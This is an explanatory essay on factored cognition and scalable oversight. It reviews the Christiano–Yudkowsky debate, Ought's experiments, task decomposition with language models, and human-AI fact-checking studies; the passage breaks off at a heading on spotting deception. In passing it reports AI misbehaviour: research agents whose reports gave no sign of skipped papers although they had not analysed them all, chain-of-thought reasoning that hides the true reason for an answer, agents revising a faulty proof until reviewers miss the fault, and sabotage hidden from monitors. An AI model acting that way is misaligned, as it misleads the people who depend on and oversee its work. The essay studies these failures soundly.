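Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic. He wanted a more capable overseer, such as a person with several copies of the model, to inspect the new model's reasoning for side effects like this. Developers would also need to identify situations where the model was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

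In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five artificial puzzles and replaced the person with a short hand-written program. In one puzzle, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, the program asks where it is after 20, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20.

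The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop can work when nobody supplies the answers, but it is not evidence that people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

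### How errors build up

Suppose that an answer depends on 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each worker is right 95% of the time. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Repeating each step helps a lot. If three workers do every step independently and the system uses the majority's answer, the chance that a step is right is

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275,

and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99275²⁰ ≈ 0.86.

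If all 781 workspaces in the larger tree had to be right, the tree would almost never succeed with one worker per question. It would succeed 0.3% of the time with three workers and, again, about 86% of the time with seven. So a tree nearly 40 times as large as the chain needs only about twice as many workers per step to be as reliable, as long as their mistakes are independent. Many real problems also don't require every answer to be exactly right. For example, a 5% error in the depth of the bathtub changes the number of dimes by only 5%.

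The gain shrinks when workers make the same mistakes. In the next table, each worker's error rate stays at 5%, but the share of errors that all three make together varies.

| Shared errors | Separate errors | Success over 20 steps, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 86% |
| 2 points | 3 points | 63% |
| 5 points | 0 points | 36% |

In the middle row, adding workers could never raise the success rate above 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In the last row, repetition does not help at all. Copies of one model, or of one person in HCH, are likely to misread a question in the same way.

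Errors also built up in the puzzle experiments, where the system's accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth because a right answer at one level required several right answers at the level below.

Ought suggested making mistakes easier to repair by keeping workspaces open. Every answer would start as "I don't know", and later workers would improve it in small steps. When an answer changed, the system would flag for revision any workspace that had used it. Ought did not settle how much this would improve reliability.

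### Can people split up hard thinking?

People already divide up enormous problems. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, points out that nobody could get to the moon alone, but humanity did. Christiano and colleagues note that organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests, and that copies of a model trained only to answer questions should not have such conflicts. But engineers on a moon programme spend years learning their part and talk to each other constantly, so their success doesn't show that strangers with 15 minutes each could do the same.

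Much of what the engineers learn is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. Ought deliberately looked for problems of this kind. A worker who gets one exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook hasn't solved the dozens of easier exercises that someone working through the book would have. People also sometimes give up on a puzzle and think of the answer the next day.

Ought replied that workers could write the knowledge down, for example by turning the textbook into a web of explicit statements that others can query. It admitted that it wasn't clear how to do this, and compared the plan to "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to build intelligence out of explicit rules. The plan's main advantage over that attempt is that the written procedure can be very slow, because a trained model will approximate the result. This helps if the earlier attempt failed because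 it needed too much computation, but not if it failed because people couldn't write the knowledge down.

Yudkowsky's test case was a group of people who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. Notes from earlier workers don't help someone who has no time to learn what they mean. The workers could blindly carry out the steps of a program that understands calculus, but then the program would be doing the thinking. Christiano replied that the way to settle this was by experiment, and that he expected such systems to manage things that seemed to him even harder.

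Some insights depend on seeing all the information at once. Suppose a patient's blood test, heart scan and travel history each look unremarkable, but together they point to a rare infection. If three workers each see one of these, they could all truthfully report nothing unusual, and the worker who combines their reports would never suspect the infection. She could ask for the raw findings, but she would need a reason to, and a long medical record would take more time to read than she has. Training a model to imitate the workers' combined answers doesn't solve this either, because although the model might learn to see the patient as a whole, the answers it learns from miss the infection.

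*AGISF Week 4* raises the related worry that some tasks can't run in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before. This is less of a problem, since workers can take turns, each continuing from the last one's notes. The summary also cites Kasparov's 1999 game against "The World", a large group of mostly amateur players who consulted grandmasters and still lost. That game is weak evidence about factored cognition because everyone could see the whole board, so it tested how well a crowd pools its opinions.

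Workers can also choose the wrong subquestions. A worker who asks for the volume of a bathtub may get the amount of water in a normal bath, which is much less than the tub holds when filled to the brim. That answer is correct for many purposes, and the worker who gave it had no way of knowing that the volume was needed for a question about coins. The final answer is then too low, even though nobody made an obvious mistake.

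Ought proposed that workers first ask how to approach a problem, then ask others to carry out the suggested approach. They could use more of the budget to choose the approach, or go a level higher and ask how to choose one. This should catch many poor ways of splitting the problem. But someone still has to judge the suggestions in 15 minutes, and a person who doesn't understand the problem may not recognise a good one. Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help a little. That requirement is easy to meet for a transit system, but harder if the person can't tell a helpful answer from a misleading one.

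### Harmful results from harmless parts

A tree that solves hard problems might still be unsafe. One worker might list people whose spouses died recently, another might check which of them own their homes, and a third might draft a friendly letter offering financial advice. Each request could have an innocent purpose, but together they are steps in a fraud.

Yudkowsky called a system like this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understood Chinese, the person inside couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that good people operating the parts of a machine likewise can't make it act on their values if none of them understands it.

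Ought's answer is to let workers inspect the tree. A worker could request a record of all the workspaces and ask others to check it for trouble, for example by finding out what the letters are for or whether some part of the system is running a very large search. But these inspectors also see only small pieces, and Ought acknowledged that understanding a large computation this way may be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

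Christiano answers that AI systems become harmful through particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever wins people's approval, rather than at random. He wants to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He accepts that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the method would not have helped.

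A very large tree could unintentionally introduce such a search. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a false argument so persuasive that honest workers pass it on. A tree of 781 workspaces will probably contain none, but a tree of 12 million will contain about 1,200. When workers choose which arguments to pass up, they may select the most persuasive ones rather than the true ones.

Safety researchers still place central hope in judging a large answer through smaller parts. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the aim of such oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. It also lists a known failure from experiments with human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

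Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle their disagreement. Christiano thought it came down to how far people can decompose thinking, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

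## Does breaking a task into small parts work in practice?

Breaking up a task works in some cases, mainly when the parts are separable, someone can check the steps, and the workers need little shared context. Trials in which people did all the parts gave weak results. Language models have done better, but usually on tasks where somebody already knew a good way to divide the work.

### Ten minutes each

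Ought (2018) built a web app called Relay to test the simplest arrangement, in which people take turns on one problem. Each participant opened a shared workspace, worked under a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, and left the workspace for the next person. Nobody had to split the problem into subquestions. In one experiment, programmers worked on math problems this way and passed on their code and notes.

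One participant made good progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. For other problems, he found a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no obvious way forward, and a few times he spent his whole turn reading.

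Suppose each person has ten minutes, reads all the earlier notes, and leaves notes that take half a minute to read. The first person has ten minutes for the problem, the eleventh has five and the twenty-first has none. The first twenty people use 200 minutes in total but work on the problem for only 105 of them, and adding more people won't help unless someone shortens the notes. Shortening them also takes time, and the person doing it has to know which details will matter later.

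The groups found the problems hard, and Ought learned little from the experiment because it was unclear whether the difficulty came from the problems or the method. Comparing the groups' progress with that of a single programmer given the same total time would help separate the two explanations.

Ought also ran experiments with trees of subquestions, but many of the subquestions were too dull to teach the researchers anything. It let some participants with full background knowledge answer those directly and gave the interesting ones to people who saw only their own small part of the task. This was a sensible way to save effort, but a tree with these helpers no longer tests whether people with little context can do the whole task.

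### Judging an argument one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of an expert's work (Ought, *What we do and why*, 2019). The best-documented evaluation experiment (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations.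 The claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought compared these arguments with shorter ones that went straight from quotations to the claim, and with the claim on its own.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

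Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. The judges did better than that when they had evidence, but they still rejected more than half of the true claims. The difference between the last two columns is too small to show that subclaims helped.

Even the 69% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results. Ought wanted to let few false claims through. Under the rule that worked best for the longest arguments, a claim passed only if almost none of the roughly 32 judgements on its steps fell below 23%, which was close to giving every judge a veto. When Ought required the median judgement on each step to exceed 75%, the method was right only 55% of the time.

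A veto suits these judges because they were inclined to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including many false ones that the experts had made up. Their estimates for the same step also varied widely, so averaging them did not reveal a shared view that individual judges had missed.

Ought examined the nine false claims that got through under a looser rule. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim linked that excitement to the film's politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because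 the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what the argument lacked.

In another case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. A reader of the whole review could work this out from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one character had graduated from college, but no short quotation was enough to show it. True claims failed for a similar reason, because a reviewer can make a film sound good over two paragraphs without praising it in any single sentence.

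Ought proposed letting the second expert explain objections in words, making each step simpler, and building larger trees. These ideas are reasonable, but Ought had not tested them. Larger trees would give the judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake, so the judges would need to agree more often than they did here.

### Why Ought turned to language models

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. Its staff explained why in Ought's *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022. Choosing a task had been about as hard as designing the method. They could have used essays, exam questions or forecasts instead of film reviews, and when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether it would have worked with a simpler task. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to carry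 over to real use.

Ought's product, Elicit, gave its staff tasks that researchers wanted done, and it used models instead of crowd workers. The staff acknowledged that the models of 2022 were barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what they could learn. Ought later sold the technology to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there (Ought, 2023).

The experiments with people were inconclusive. They gave little evidence that strangers working for a few minutes each could do hard thinking together, but they also didn't show that hard thinking can't be split up.

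### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

OpenAI had meanwhile tried a task with an obvious way to divide it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels far too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

As a made-up example, a novel of 100,000 words splits into 200 passages of 500 words. If the model summarizes each in 50 words, 10,000 words remain. A second round reduces those to 1,000, which the model then condenses into a summary of the whole book. The model has done 221 small jobs, and a person who wants to check the last one reads 1,000 words instead of 100,000. People trained the model by writing summaries for such small jobs and choosing between the model's attempts, so they did not need to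 read the book.

Wu and colleagues then asked people who had read the books to rate the final summaries out of seven. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. The best model's summaries were rated 6 about 5% of the time and 5 about 15% of the time. *AGISF Week 4* says most of the summaries were good, which overstates these results.

The typical weakness was a lack of coherence. Many summaries read like a list of events, and *AGISF Week 4* suggests that the method may lose the overall plot. Suppose a character borrows a key in chapter two and the murder in chapter thirty depends on it. Nothing in chapter two shows that the key matters, so the model's summary of that chapter omits it, and a person checking the last step can't tell that the key ever existed.

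Current models can take in a whole novel, so the 2021 system is now mostly of historical interest. But any system that condenses material before the purpose is clear still risks losing details that turn out to matter.

### Finding the step that fails

A question about a scientific paper is easier to divide than a plot. In its *AMA*, Ought gave the example of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The system divides this into separate questions about the participants and the researchers. For the participants, the questions are whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention one, and whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A model can answer the last question from a few sentences and point to the relevant words.

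*Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought, describes how people improved systems that break a task into small parts. A developer ran the system on papers with known answers and used a program that displayed every call to the model. When the final answer was wrong, she looked for the step that caused the error and repaired it, for example by splitting it further, giving it more text or having the model reason before answering. She then ran everything again.

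| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging how well participants stuck to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-technology papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, though the finished systems still got about a third of the answers wrong. The later versions had more steps, but skilled people had also spent hours refining them on these same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Splitting the work helped those people see what to fix, and this may have improved the results more than the splitting itself.

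Ought's developers could see the whole system, knew the right answers and could rerun a single step as often as they liked. The relay programmers had none of these advantages and started from whatever the last person left.

### Separate answers and honest reasoning

When a model does all the parts, another reason to split a question is to find out how the model really reached its answer. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought. *AGISF Week 4* notes that this reasoning can misrepresent the true reason for the answer. For instance, if a user hints that the answer is B, a model may pick B and write an argument for it that never mentions the hint.

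Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared three methods in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one continuous text. In the third, it wrote subquestions, separate copies of the model answered them without seeing the original question, and the model then received the answers and gave its conclusion.

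The researchers cut the model's stated reasoning short or planted mistakes in it to see whether its conclusion changed. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. They also added misleading hints and measured how much these lowered accuracy.

Answering the subquestions separately was the most faithful method overall, followed by answering them in one text and then by ordinary chain of thought. However, ordinary chain of thought was the most accurate method, and answering separately was somewhat less accurate.

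The gain and the loss probably both come from hiding the original question from each copy. A copy that sees only "Does this plant grow in deserts?" can't bend its answer towards a hint in the original question, but it also can't use helpful details, such as which of two plants with the same name the user meant. Engineers can give the copy more context to recover the accuracy, but that context may include the hint.

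The tests show that the conclusion depends on the subanswers, but not whether those subanswers are true. They also don't show how each copy of the model reached its subanswer, though less reasoning is hidden when the question is narrow and the answer is short.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most spectacular success comes from a children's puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used 20 discs, which makes

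2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Their system completed all of them correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the current arrangement of the discs, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, but no earlier history. It replied with the next move and the new arrangement.

For each move, the system kept asking until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out replies that were overlong or in the wrong format, on the theory that a model which rambles is more likely to be confused. If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the correct move wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

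pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose p, the chance that a single reply is correct, is 0.998. A system that takes the first reply makes a mistake about every 500 moves, so it has almost no chance of completing a million moves without one. If the system instead samples replies until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about eight in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole run is under 1%. Most moves need only three calls. These figures assume that mistakes are independent.

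Few tasks suit the method so well. People already knew the rule for solving the puzzle, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the problem. The whole state of the puzzle fits in a few lines, and each move has one right answer, so independent replies can agree word for word. An ordinary computer program using the same rule can solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a long chain of model calls can be made reliable, but it provides hardly any evidence about discovering the steps, which Ought identified in 2018 as the real difficulty. Ought's film judges also had several votes on every step, but they disagreed so much that more votes would not have produced the same certainty as in this experiment.

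### When several agents beat one

Most commercial systems divide work less finely. A lead agent splits up a job, several other agents work on the pieces with their own tools, and the lead agent combines their results. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that such a team beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test of research questions. A typical task is finding the board members of many companies, where each agent can research a different company.

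The team also used far more computing, processing about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a related test of web searching, the amount of text the agents processed explained most of the variation in their scores. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from the extra computing, and a comparison with a single agent given the same amount would have been fairer. Anthropic considered the arrangement a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other, and gave most programming as an example.

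Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, keeping the tools and computing budgets comparable. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different parts of a company at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Each action in the game uses up materials and changes what the player can do next, so an agent that doesn't know exactly what the others have done plans badly.

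Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. When its success rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents tended to help little or do harm, because the work of coordinating them outweighed what they contributed. Mistakes spread much further when agents worked independently and nobody compared their results than when a coordinator reviewed them. These figures come from four sets of tasks and the models of 2025, so the 45% threshold may not hold for other tasks or models.

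Reviewing agents can miss errors. In Google DeepMind's 2026 system for mathematicians, agents sometimes revised a faulty proof until the reviewing agents stopped noticing the fault. A coordinator can check a company's revenue against its accounts more easily than it can check a subtle step in a proof.

The trials with people and with models agree fairly well on what kind of task to choose.

| Task | Separable parts | Steps easy to check | Little shared context | Result |
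|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay programming | Sometimes | Often | No | Inconclusive |
| Claims about film reviews | Partly | No | No | Slightly better than chance |
| Summaries of novels | Partly | Yes, against the passage | No | Events kept, plot often lost |
| Questions about papers | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Large gains after repairs |
| Towers of Hanoi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No mistakes |
| Financial analysis by agents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Better than one agent |
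| Planning in Minecraft | No | Partly | No | Worse than one agent |

The table's entries are rough judgements made after the results were known, so they can suggest where to try decomposition but can't confirm the pattern. Shared context seems to matter most, since the steps of a book summary were easy to check but the summary still failed to convey the plot.

### What explicit steps are still good for

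Many early systems split tasks because the model could read only a few pages or make only one inference at a time. Those reasons have weakened. Models now read very long documents, and reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, break problems down without a person designing the steps.

Elicit, a company founded on breaking tasks into parts, has accordingly handed much of that work to the model. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Radically Better Reasoning*, Elicit's founders Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun describe replacing a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting and writing with agents that plan the work themselves. They began this change in spring 2025.

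It kept explicit steps for carrying out the plan. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. Their reports gave no sign that they had skipped any papers, but their answers to a later question indicated that they had not analysed all 100. He blames training that rewards results that look good, regardless of the process that produced them.

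In Elicit, the agent writes a short program that might screen every paper and then extract the same data from each. Ordinary software runs the program, so the agent can't skip a paper and claim that it didn't. Byun says that item 9,999 gets the same treatment as item 5 and that no competing model can guarantee this. However, Byun and Stuhlmüller are founders selling the product, and the test was a single anecdote. Stuhlmüller also mentioned that Anthropic had recently released a similar feature.

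Such a record is useful to a person who has to rely on the result, even if splitting the work makes the answer no more accurate. She can see which papers the system read, open one that surprises her, compare the extracted number with the original, and rerun that step alone. With a single long answer, she would have to trust the model's own account of what it did, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

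Running the same step 10,000 times also repeats any mistake in it 10,000 times. If the program extracts side effects from each drug trial but nobody thought to ask how many patients dropped out, every entry can be correct and the conclusion still wrong. An inspector has to know enough about drug trials to notice that the question is missing. Ought's judges could not do this because each of them read only one step.

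## Can people and AI together check AI answers better than either alone?

People and AI together can check answers better than either alone on at least one task, judging whether a single sentence is factually accurate. On wider sets of questions, combining them has barely helped. People got many items right that the AI got wrong, but researchers could not reliably tell which items those were, and people who saw the AI's answers got fewer of those items right.

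### Two early results

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get good answers from a model that often knew more than they did but also made mistakes. Non-experts answered exam questions, and questions about long passages that they had too little time to read properly. They could chat with a language model they knew was unreliable. With its help, they scored well above both the model alone and people working unaided.

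So people and the model needed only a plain chat window to do better together than either did alone. But the questions had known answers, and the model was weak by later standards and not deliberately misleading.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a trade-off between finding more real bugs and reporting fewer that don't exist. Suppose a program contains ten bugs. A cautious critic might list six problems, five of them real, while a thorough one might list fourteen, eight of them real. The thorough critic finds three more bugs, but the programmer also has to investigate six false reports instead of one.

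People who reviewed code with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues count this as a failure to outperform the AI alone. That is fair if only the number of bugs found matters, but a programmer who has to investigate every false alarm would prefer the human-AI team.

### Fact-checking one sentence at a time

The main evidence since then comes from three studies led by Rishub Jain, which used similar methods. The first used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for example, a typical sentence might state that certain nutrients fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth. Less specialised raters, recruited online, then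 judged the same sentences and could search the web.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts step by step. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

| Who judges the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
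| The same, but people see evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority of people, without explaining the difference. Either way, they did worse than the AI.)

Routing worked because of 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI got 60.5% of these right, not much better than a coin toss, while the majority of people got 71.3%. Giving these sentences to people therefore produced about

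280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

more correct verdicts, which is 1.6 points over the whole set.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold from the results on the same 1,918 sentences and had no separate set to test it on. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance patterns in the sample, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too high. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. The 62% threshold also worked in a later round with new human judgements, but that round used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

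### Why showing the verdict backfired

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. People were already better than the AI on these, but its web searches could still be useful when its conclusions were wrong. One group of raters worked without help, and nine others each saw a different part of the AI's work:

- One group saw only the search results.
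- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One saw a "debate", in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't.

Only the search results with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for the unaided group, the group that saw these results, and a group that saw them along with the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

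| Shown to raters | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. If the AI is right on 60.5% of the sentences, raters who score 86% on those and 69.8% overall must score about 45% on the rest. The paper confirms that they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. Adding the verdict made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and most of the benefit disappeared.

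Raters who see the AI's verdict can adopt it without deciding for themselves what the quotations prove, as they would have to if they saw only the quotations. Routing makes adopting the verdict riskier, because the AI is wrong on about 40% of the sentences sent to people. The quotations may still be good when the verdict is wrong. For example, the AI might find the right web page but misread it, and a person who reads the same page can correct the mistake.

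Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning. A verdict alone seemed to do some harm too, but the drop could have been due to chance. Raters who saw the debate did not over-rely on the AI, but they scored only 64.9%, no better than without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group and may have stopped paying attention. Search results without selected quotations also made no clear difference.

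Raters followed the AI's wrong verdicts even though the interface carried a warning that its output could be misleading. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still followed the wrong verdicts.

### What happened when raters got better

To get the 91.3% result, Jain and colleagues collected more judgements from people who saw the quotations. Their majority judgement was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the quotations, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join again. In a later round, individual unaided raters got 74.1% of the sentences right, almost the same as the 75.1% for individuals who had seen quotations, so most of the apparent benefit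 could have come from practice.

By that later round, quotations no longer helped, as routing reached 90.3% without them and 90.5% with them. Showing people everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

An experienced rater probably finds the relevant web page herself, so she learns little from the AI's quotations. A wrong verdict can still mislead her, and it does more damage because she is more likely to have been right without it. Weaker raters may also have stopped taking part, which would raise the average as practice would. The best evidence for showing quotations is therefore the six-point gain over the unaided group, which applies to fairly inexperienced raters.

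### Trying the method on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the result would hold for other kinds of questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering web searches, long stories, graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people recruited online answered them. The researchers dropped one test on which the AI scored 98%. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results. This split avoids the main statistical weakness of the first study.

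The AI got 68.9% of those 952 items right, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone.

The study had almost no chance of detecting a gain that small. Xu and colleagues calculated that if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study like this would find a significant result only 5.4% of the time (its statistical power), barely more than the 5% expected if there were no effect. The result is therefore compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss. They had planned for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect a gain like the one in fact-checking, but the effect turned out much smaller and only 952 items were available for the final test.

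There was also less to gain from combining the two, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%.

The AI's confidence was not much use in finding those items. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Every measure of confidence that Xu and colleagues tried scored about 0.5 on the conversations that might contain deception. In one set of these conversations, an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging a task, and the model was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident.

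In fact-checking, people did better than the AI on low-confidence sentences, but the low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' study were mostly hard for both people and the AI. On 122 low-confidence test items, the AI scored 37.7% and people's majority answer scored 35.2%.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on these items. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

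The paper calls this over-reliance, but it is milder than what happened in fact-checking, since people did not get worse on the items the AI got wrong. They just did not catch many more of its mistakes. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

### Splitting a question between a person and a model

The other kind of help, subtask delegation, tests factored cognition directly by dividing the subtasks between a person and a model. For example, one question is which of the films Catherine Deneuve produced is the oldest. The model might split this into finding the films she produced, finding the year of each and picking the earliest. It answers every subtask and rates its confidence in each answer. The person has to answer any subtask where that confidence is below 80%, and may also correct the others. The model then combines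 the answers into a final one.

On average, the model split each item into about nine subtasks and sent a fifth of them to people. The table shows how many of the 122 low-confidence items each arrangement got right, using the majority answer where several people answered.

| Type of question | Items | People unaided | AI alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
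| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Possible deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues write that both kinds of help improved people's accuracy on these items, but their own figures show that splitting the questions lowered it overall. People got 36 items right when the questions were split and 43 without help, while the AI got 46 right.

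The gains came on questions that separate into independent parts. The web searches are the best example of a real division of labour, because people received nearly half of the subtasks and the combined answers beat both people and the AI. But a lead of two questions out of 20 could easily be luck. On long stories, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was exactly the AI's own, so the improvement over unaided people came almost entirely from the AI's work.

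For the conversations, the question was whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model instead split up whatever the conversation was about. If the assistant was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the assistant was up to something. A person tossing a coin would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and the chance of getting all 17 wrong would be

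0.5¹⁷ ≈ 1 in 131,000.

So the method probably wasn't answering the question badly so much as failing to answer it at all. A better prompt might fix that.

It is less clear why the number of right answers on GPQA fell from six to one. The correct answer was always the first option, which may have helped unaided people who favoured it, and splitting the question could have removed that advantage. Xu and colleagues doubt that the answer's position mattered much, but with only 12 questions it is hard to tell.

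The paper also contradicts itself on whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. The method description and screenshots show that they did, but the results section says that they answered without seeing them. The paper gives this as a reason why splitting did not lead to the same pattern of reliance as showing two answers, an explanation that fails if people did see the proposed answers.

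### Spotting deception and unsafe plans

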